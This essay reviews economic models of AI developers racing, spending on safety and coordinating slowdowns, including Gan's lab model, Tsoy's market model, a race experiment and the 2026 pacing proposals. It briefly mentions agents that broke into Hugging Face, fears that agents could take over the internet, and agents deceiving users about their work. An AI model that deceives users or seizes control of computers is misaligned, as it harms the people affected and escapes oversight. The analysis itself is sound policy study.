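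Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario and depend on assumptions such as the 75% starting risk, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact percentages.

### What developers release

Developers often have good reason not to release a system that is obviously unsafe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore worries more about AI systems that behave well enough to be tempting to use than about those that behave too badly to be useful. Safety work could make a badly behaved system tempting to use without removing the underlying danger. Trammell raises the possibility that training on human feedback may have done this by making models reliable enough for labs to feel comfortable releasing more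 capable ones.

*AI Safety* (2024) compares a safety measure to a climber's chalk. A climber who would fall from a low height without chalk can use it to climb high enough for a fall to kill her. Similarly, a measure that prevents early failures could let an AI system become more powerful before it fails, so that the failure does more harm.

The argument works if the measure only postpones a failure. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a later one 1,000. Postponing the failure would add 990 units, and the measure would reduce expected harm only if it also prevented more than 99% of the later failures. But this calculation leaves out the benefits of the stronger system and anything people learn about safety in the meantime. It also assumes that nobody stops the system before it becomes so powerful. In the argument's favor, developers might learn something from a small early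 failure that helps them prevent a large one.

With the release of Claude Fable 5, safeguards came before wider use of a dangerous capability. Anthropic had been waiting for strong enough safeguards, so at least one leading developer was holding back by 2026. If the safeguards prevented 90% of the harm from each use but use grew twentyfold, total harm would double. If use grew only fivefold, total harm would halve. Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show which is closer to the truth. The public also benefited from having the model.

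The filters did little to reduce dangers outside the topics they covered, such as an agent deceiving its user about its work, and wider release exposed more people to those dangers. A safeguard against one danger can increase another if it leads a developer to release a model that has both.

We can't tell from a single release how much of the extra use the filters caused. Commercial pressure might have led Anthropic to release the model within a few months even with weaker filters. If so, the filters did more good and encouraged less risk-taking than the dates suggest. A better test would compare many release decisions and record which models a developer held back, which safeguard led it to release them, and how much harm followed.

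### Safety work that invites less risk-taking

Trammell advises safety researchers to prefer work on systems that developers would deploy anyway over work that mainly lets developers deploy systems they would otherwise hold back. An example of the preferred kind is fixing a fault in a coding agent that thousands of companies already use. Researchers also have a reason to work on stronger systems, because fewer people are working on their safety and each researcher's contribution is less likely to replace somebody else's.

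Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also less likely to backfire, because the results can show a developer that its model is less safe than it thought, and the developer would then take less risk.

A limit on capability would prevent the offset directly. In the one-lab example with k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raised survival to 78%, but survival fell to 47% once the lab responded by increasing its capability. If a rule held the lab's capability at 1, survival would stay at 78%. The lab would have a reason to oppose the rule, even though it would make everyone safer, because the lab's expected payoff would be 1.56 instead of 1.89.

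## How competition changes what developers spend on safety

The lab in Trammell's model had no rivals. When developers compete, being careful carries the added risk of losing the prize to a rival, as in the two-lab example. But competition also gives developers a reason to be careful, because customers can leave a company whose products cause accidents. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who the accidents hurt.

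### Teams racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

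The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same *s*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

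s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less to lose if the winning AI is unsafe, but it gains as much as before by reducing safety.

Teams that know more about capabilities behave differently. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. When µ is 3, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

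| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all increase the danger. A higher µ reduces it, because cutting corners then adds little to a team's score compared with skill.

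Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, and µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The result about knowledge is the least certain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees winning the race.

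Enmity may be easier to change than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers that promise to share very large profits. A team that gets part of the winner's profits loses less by coming second, so the promise works like a reduction in enmity.

### More firms, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives but slows the firm down.

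If the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Speed lets any firm have AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also gains from speed by beating them to it. For example, a single firm with 120 units might spend 40 on speed and 80 on safety. If four firms with 30 units each spend 20 on speed and 10 on safety, the industry would spend 80 on speed and 40 on safety.

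In Gan's model, three labs race both because they want to beat one another to the prize and because each bears only a third of the danger its research adds for all three. The table shows what happens when Gan removes either reason or changes the number of labs.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab bears all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
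| Arriving early doesn't help a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 81% |

Removing either reason slows the labs greatly, because the two reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take far more risk for the same prize.

Gan assumed that three labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then calculated that a one-year lead would have to multiply a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5 for that to be their best choice. Because the 50% is an assumption, the results don't show how hard real labs are racing. Gan also fixed safety research at 5% of computing power, so the labs in the table can choose only how fast to go.

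Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, so adding labs doesn't split a fixed pool of resources. The effect of adding labs depends more on how their risks combine. If each lab adds its own risk to the total, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Competition can also make firms wait. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model in *AI Safety and Competition*, a firm may delay entry to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. If every firm waits for another to go first, too few enter. The model also produces a race to the bottom when moving first is valuable, and this race becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

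### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI becomes more dangerous as more firms join the race. At what they call the critical market size, it becomes so dangerous that it has negative value for the firm that reaches it. Firms keep racing even beyond this size.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, reaching AGI first is worth 0 on average. If extra firms raise the chance to 60%, it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

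But a firm that drops out can't stop the others. If a rival reaches AGI first at the same level of danger, the firm that dropped out gets −60. If it stays in the race with four equal rivals, it has a one in five chance of winning, so it gets −60 + 0.2 × 40 = −52. Dropping out would be better only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe to below 52%.

UChicago Harris (2026), which interviewed Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, notes that this could explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on the technology. They could also sincerely support a rule that slows every firm, since it would relieve the pressure on each one. Another explanation is that they think the danger is well below the level at which AGI stops being worth having. We can't tell from their behaviour alone which explanation is right.

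In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), racing firms deploy early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". In the paper's example, raising the harm from a catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 makes winning worth −560 and losing −600, so firms still prefer winning by 40. This result holds only if the probability of catastrophe is the same whoever wins and however many firms race. If the harm is 1,000, a firm with four equal rivals should drop out if doing so would lower that probability from 60% to 59%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a firm that thinks its own choices affect the risk.

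In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, and a high enough risk leads to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in the models of Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al., each firm decides only once, so no firm can slow down on condition that its rivals do the same.

### When more resources make a race safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer below the critical market size but more dangerous above it.

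A likely reason is that firms want AGI soon when they are below the critical size, because it is worth having, but would like to postpone it when they are above that size. Below the critical size, if all firms have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so each firm gains less by rushing and can spend more on safety. Above it, a firm's own restraint delays AGI less when its rivals have more resources. Suppose five equally fast firms would together reach AGI in 10 years. If one stopped, the others would need 12.5 years, a delay of 2.5 years. If all five were twice as fast, they would need 5 years, and the delay if one stopped would be only 1.25 years.

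A limit on computing power could therefore help when many firms are racing and do harm when only two or three are. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both speed and safety. The model also supports the case for a public project that puts safety first, which would be a safer route to AGI and could encourage private firms to be more careful. Merging firms or capping entry would still weaken competition, which has drawbacks that the model leaves out.

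Jensen and colleagues found a different condition for when expensive computing power makes a race safer. In their model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's performance is

p = B × Xₚ^β

and its safety, measured as the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power the firm spends on performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive that spending is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

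If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so the odds fall as spending grows if θ is greater than α/β. When firms are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely under the same condition.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a firm starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If θ is 2 and the firm doubles its spending on both safety and capability, its odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, an 86% chance. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises them to about 10.7 to 1, or 91%. Cheaper computing power therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is 2 and less likely when it is 0.5.

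A large enough subsidy to one firm can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes. The firm's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the subsidised firm would want to keep improving it even with no rivals left.

A smaller subsidy can make things worse, even if it goes to the more careful firm, because the rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful firm may not be able to make up for it. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the careful firm is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the firms' views are closer, or either firm can cause a disaster, the careful firm may be the wrong one to subsidise.

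Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they tested these claims by computer at many values and regard them as robust patterns rather than strict mathematical results. A government would struggle to use either model to decide whether to tax computing power, because it would need to know how θ compares with α/β and how many firms are too many.

### Customers who pay for safer models

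Most companies that use AI buy a model from a developer and build products on it, rather than racing to develop AI themselves. They lose money if the model misbehaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency could pay the developer for a safer model or use its own data to train the model further.

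In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training, and each firm then negotiates a fee to use the system. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and then they compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each extra example helps less than the last.

Competing firms add more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Part of its gain comes at their expense, and much of the advantage disappears when every firm makes the same improvement. The same business stealing makes AI labs race, but here it increases spending on safety.

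Competing firms can even spend more than is best for market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus the benefits that consumers get from the products. This happens when

γ² × (m − 1) + γ > 2

where *m* is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.8, three firms are enough. If it is 0.5, it takes eight. With five firms, a γ of 0.8 and accidents that fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each firm's model gets about 91% more safety data than would be best for industry profit and 9% more than would be best for market welfare. However, Tsoy's measure of welfare doesn't directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers, so that extra 9% may not be wasteful.

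Each new competitor reduces the other firms' profits, which leaves them less able to invest. Adding a firm can reduce total safety investment when there are few firms but increase it when there are many, because the developer can then spread the cost of a safer model over more customers.

The developer tends to spend too little on safety because its customer firms keep part of the benefit. When these firms also train the AI model themselves, the developer does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. This figure assumes a subscription fee, equal bargaining power and data that is only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (ρ = 0.5 in the economic model). The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

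Tsoy compares several ways to increase safety spending:

- Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety can raise spending without public subsidies. A moderate minimum for the developer can even raise industry profit, but a very strict one could make the developer leave the market or make firms stop using AI.
- Fines for accidents make safety more valuable to firms, but reduce their profits and may slow adoption.
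- Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but somebody has to pay for them. A subsidy to the developer deals most directly with its tendency to spend too little, and taxes on the companies that benefit could cover part of the cost.

These comparisons assume perfect enforcement. If a developer can pass an audit without making its AI safer, the case for audits is much weaker. The comparisons also assume that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful. That fits errors like the chatbot's better than it fits the filters on Claude Fable 5, which do make the AI less useful.

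### Harm that customers don't notice

In Tsoy's model, accidents are minor rather than catastrophic, and the companies that can prevent them also pay for them. But harm to outsiders is an externality, so a travel agency, for example, has no reason to pay for a model that refuses to help criminals attack a hospital.

Suppose one safety measure costs 10 and prevents harm of 15 to customers. Another also costs 10 but prevents harm of 4 to customers and 100 to outsiders. If customers will pay for the harm they avoid, the developer can profit by 5 on the first measure but would lose 6 on the second. The second would benefit society far more, but competition makes it harder for a developer to absorb the loss.

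*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, but argues that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. Its evidence includes a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are weak evidence of how much firms spend, but the pattern is consistent with customers paying for reliability and not for other people's protection.

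The same developer can face both kinds of competition. It may spend heavily to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files, because customers would notice, but cut a month of tests of whether the agent could help someone make biological weapons, so that it can release before a rival. Its total safety budget could grow even as it spends less on preventing the worst harms.

### An experiment on falling behind

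Models assume that developers calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple race. In each round, pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

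Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. Always choosing the unsafe option brought the risk to its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

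The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the opponent did.

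Falling behind had a smaller effect, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen the safe option, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% (p = 0.048), which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent had played safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to make another unsafe choice.

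The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so they need another experiment to confirm them. They assigned only the maximum risk, not who fell behind or who faced an unsafe opponent, so an opponent's unsafe choice might partly be a response to the player's own earlier behaviour. A follow-up could test much more reliably whether unsafe play spreads by assigning some players a computer opponent with a fixed pattern of choices.

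The experiment is a poor guide to how often large AI firms will cut corners. A firm's decision involves managers, engineers, lawyers and investors, who may restrain one another or add to the pressure. Firms also can't see every safety decision a rival makes, and they have many more than two options. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much firms care about harm to outsiders.

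It is more useful as a reason to doubt that a higher penalty for an accident will always make competitors careful. If firms copy a rival's unsafe choices, as the players seem to have done, stopping the first firm that makes such a choice could prevent several others from doing the same.

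## Whether competitors can slow down together

If competitors copy one another's unsafe choices, they may also copy restraint. Pacing means developing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. Rivals could overtake a developer that paces alone, so it wants to know whether they will slow down too and how it could tell.

### A year of calls to slow down

Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, when it warned that AI might soon design its own successors. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

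*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

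Under this kind of pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that another year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk. The plan is for each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and for democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

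The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a slowdown could prolong its advantage.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of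 accelerating ambition*), but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. It leaves open the possibility of a later law. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include speed limits on using AI to improve AI. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

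Amodei hopes rivals will copy good practices because job applicants and customers reward companies that adopt them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

### When both firms would rather slow down

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a law requiring it. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is still safe, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

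Nobody faces any risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate can grow as the gap widens. This is a state risk, so a firm that stops above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm's profit is proportional to

e^(αA − βR)

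where *A* is the firm's capability and *R* is its rival's. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of α a year, and its rival's racing lowers it at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth but avoids the hazard. Both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

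effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing rate does. Suppose α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. The bar is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% a year. With a discount rate of 20% a year, pacing together is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing together is worth 8.3 times if the hazard is 2% a year, but only 5 times if it is 10%.

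Even when both firms prefer pacing, they may still race. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, its rival sets the frontier and the danger is as great as before. A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. But while the rival keeps racing, slowing down costs the leader (1 − g)α in growth, or 15% a year in the example. This gives three regions:

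| Effective hazard in the example | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | The firms race |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing is stable and racing isn't |

In the middle region, as in the deadlier two-lab game, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can sustain pacing with the threat that if either one races, both will race forever after. This doesn't require a contract, which is useful because antitrust law may prevent one. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

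Pacing has to start before capability gets too far ahead of safety. If the gap is already large, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, and the leader would rather keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires the leader to give up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does. Amodei instead wants a coordinated slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would need a rule that slowed everyone equally. Karpf's point about who is winning is therefore a stronger objection to Amodei's plan than to pacing in general.

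Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two bars in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. In Gan's model, however, better safety research led labs to race faster. Safety research can therefore make restraint both easier and less necessary, and which effect is stronger depends on how developers respond.

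The public might find these thresholds far too high. A hazard rate of 5% a year amounts to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, and below that rate both firms do better by racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted the losses to society. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, a law that made both firms pace would leave each of them worse off, but it could easily be positive-sum if the public's losses were included.

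### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so a firm could break an agreement to pace long before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that races in secret for eight months when *g* is 0.5 gains the equivalent of four months of full-speed progress. Its rival can then start racing too, but can't close the gap.

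Pacing fails below the lower bar and can hold above the upper bar, however long firms can hide their progress. Between the bars, it holds only if that delay is short enough. In the earlier example, with a constant hazard of 6% a year, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about eight months. At 10% a year, the limit is about four years, because racing is so dangerous that even a long head start isn't worth it.

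This is a good argument for putting outside evaluators inside companies. If an evaluator reports how capable a company's unreleased models are, the company gains less by racing in secret, and its rivals have less reason to fear that it will. The accord's auditors could do the same, but only if competitors can see their reports, not just the company's board. Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

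### A rule that binds every lab

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%.

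The rule would limit capability research to 0.06% of each lab's computing power, which is close to a pause. The labs would still finish, because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months they would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start.

By Gan's formula, each lab's expected payoff would more than triple under the rule, making it a Pareto improvement among the labs. The formula excludes effects on everyone else, including customers, who would wait more than four years longer for the most capable systems.

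| Policy | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety, with no limit on speed | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the labs also speed up. With the same safety share and the best common limit on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could reduce the risk by increasing safety work, but wouldn't slow the race.

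The model probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. Gan's labs can use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capability research, leaving none for customers, because their payoffs don't include customer revenue during the race. A real lab that stopped serving customers would soon run short of money. A safety requirement might therefore work better in practice than in the model, though each lab would still have a reason to go faster.

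Labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In the ideal case, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But in practice, labs publish after delays and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing a finished model's weights is not enough, since a lab can still keep its next discovery secret.

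### The value of a month

Whether slowing down helps depends on how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month. If the total hazard is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. At the racing pace, the value of a month is 8.3%, meaning that an extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.083, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

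A racing lab turns down a delay that valuable because finishing a month sooner raises its expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from getting the money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, it will accept a month's delay only if that month is worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

A common rule delays every lab equally, so it doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and it accounts for all the hazard. The labs as a group should keep slowing down until another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, which is why the best common pace is so much slower than the racing pace.

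The value of an extra month of delay can also be negative, because people are exposed to existing systems for longer. At the racing pace in Gan's main scenario, what researchers learn in an extra month removes about 10.8% of the hazard, while the extra exposure adds 2.6%. If researchers learned nothing, every extra month would make a catastrophe more likely, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

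Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little similarly depends on how much researchers could have learned during it. The case for pacing now depends on how much they can learn with the extra time, and Gan generously assumes in the model that a year of safety research at the normal level reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

### One lab slowing alone

If one lab in Gan's model slows to the best common pace alone, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if every lab slowed to that pace.

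By Gan's formulas, the lab that slows down sees its chance of winning the prize drop from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after allowing for the better odds of survival, while each rival's more than doubles. The total gain is large, but a lab's investors would probably object to giving most of it to competitors.

Anthropic's own restraint is far milder. In the model, a lab that starts level with two rivals and falls six weeks behind sees its chance of winning drop from 33% to 31%. Such a short delay can show that Anthropic is willing to give something up, and perhaps encourage others to do the same, but it adds little time for research.

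Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold without a law. A major reason they differ is that in Gan's model each lab chooses one share of computing power for the whole period, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's progress, but only when they can see it. Their result therefore supports voluntary pacing only where firms can monitor each other well.

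The danger in Gan's main scenario would also favour pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard rate of about 92% a year, far above the thresholds in the earlier example. But profits might also grow much faster during those 18 months. With *g* at 0.5, racing could remain stable if a firm's own progress multiplied its profits more than sixfold each year.

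The 18 months and the 75% starting risk of catastrophe in Gan's illustrative scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's assumption about learning rests on a judgement from the same example that strict safety rules would reduce the 75% to 40%. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, the model no longer accounts for labs choosing to use 50% of their computing power for capability research.

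### When the rival is another country

Countries have the same problem as companies, but no government can impose a common rule on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this reasoning with a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two countries either races to build it or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its AI is safe.

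A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control is worth −*C* to both countries. In the harshest version of the model, losing safely is worth 0. Suppose the countries are equally capable, and a racing country has an 82% chance of beating one that pauses. The formulas then give these expected payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
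| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.57 | Pause 0.06, race 0.28 | Race |
| 4 | Pause 0.50, race 0.20 | Pause −0.31, race −0.18 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | Pause 0.50, race −0.53 | Pause −1.04, race −1.08 | Pause |

Countries face a prisoner's dilemma only when losing control of AI is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, a country should pause if it expects its rival to pause, so trust matters. Above that, it should pause even if its rival is certain to race. An untrustworthy rival therefore makes restraint futile when the danger is moderate, but not when it is extreme, and human extinction would presumably be above the higher limit.

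The limits also depend on how much racing improves a country's chance of winning. If a racing country beats a pausing one 68% of the time instead of 82%, the higher limit falls from 8.9 to 2.2. A government that is unsure whether racing would help it win therefore has much less reason to race.

If a country pauses while an equal rival races, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, and the country's own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. A country with a big lead can reduce the risk much more by pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries took the same approach. If it pauses while the other races, it still wins about 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. When losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader should pause even though its rival will race.

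Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops when one country succeeds. In reality, the loser might continue and later lose control of its own AI, so the danger would remain even if the winner kept control of its AI. They also note that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be less than the actual danger. A president facing an election may care more about the next few years than about a catastrophe that might come later.

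Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. A country's choices affect what its rival does, so a government that races because it expects a race may help cause one.

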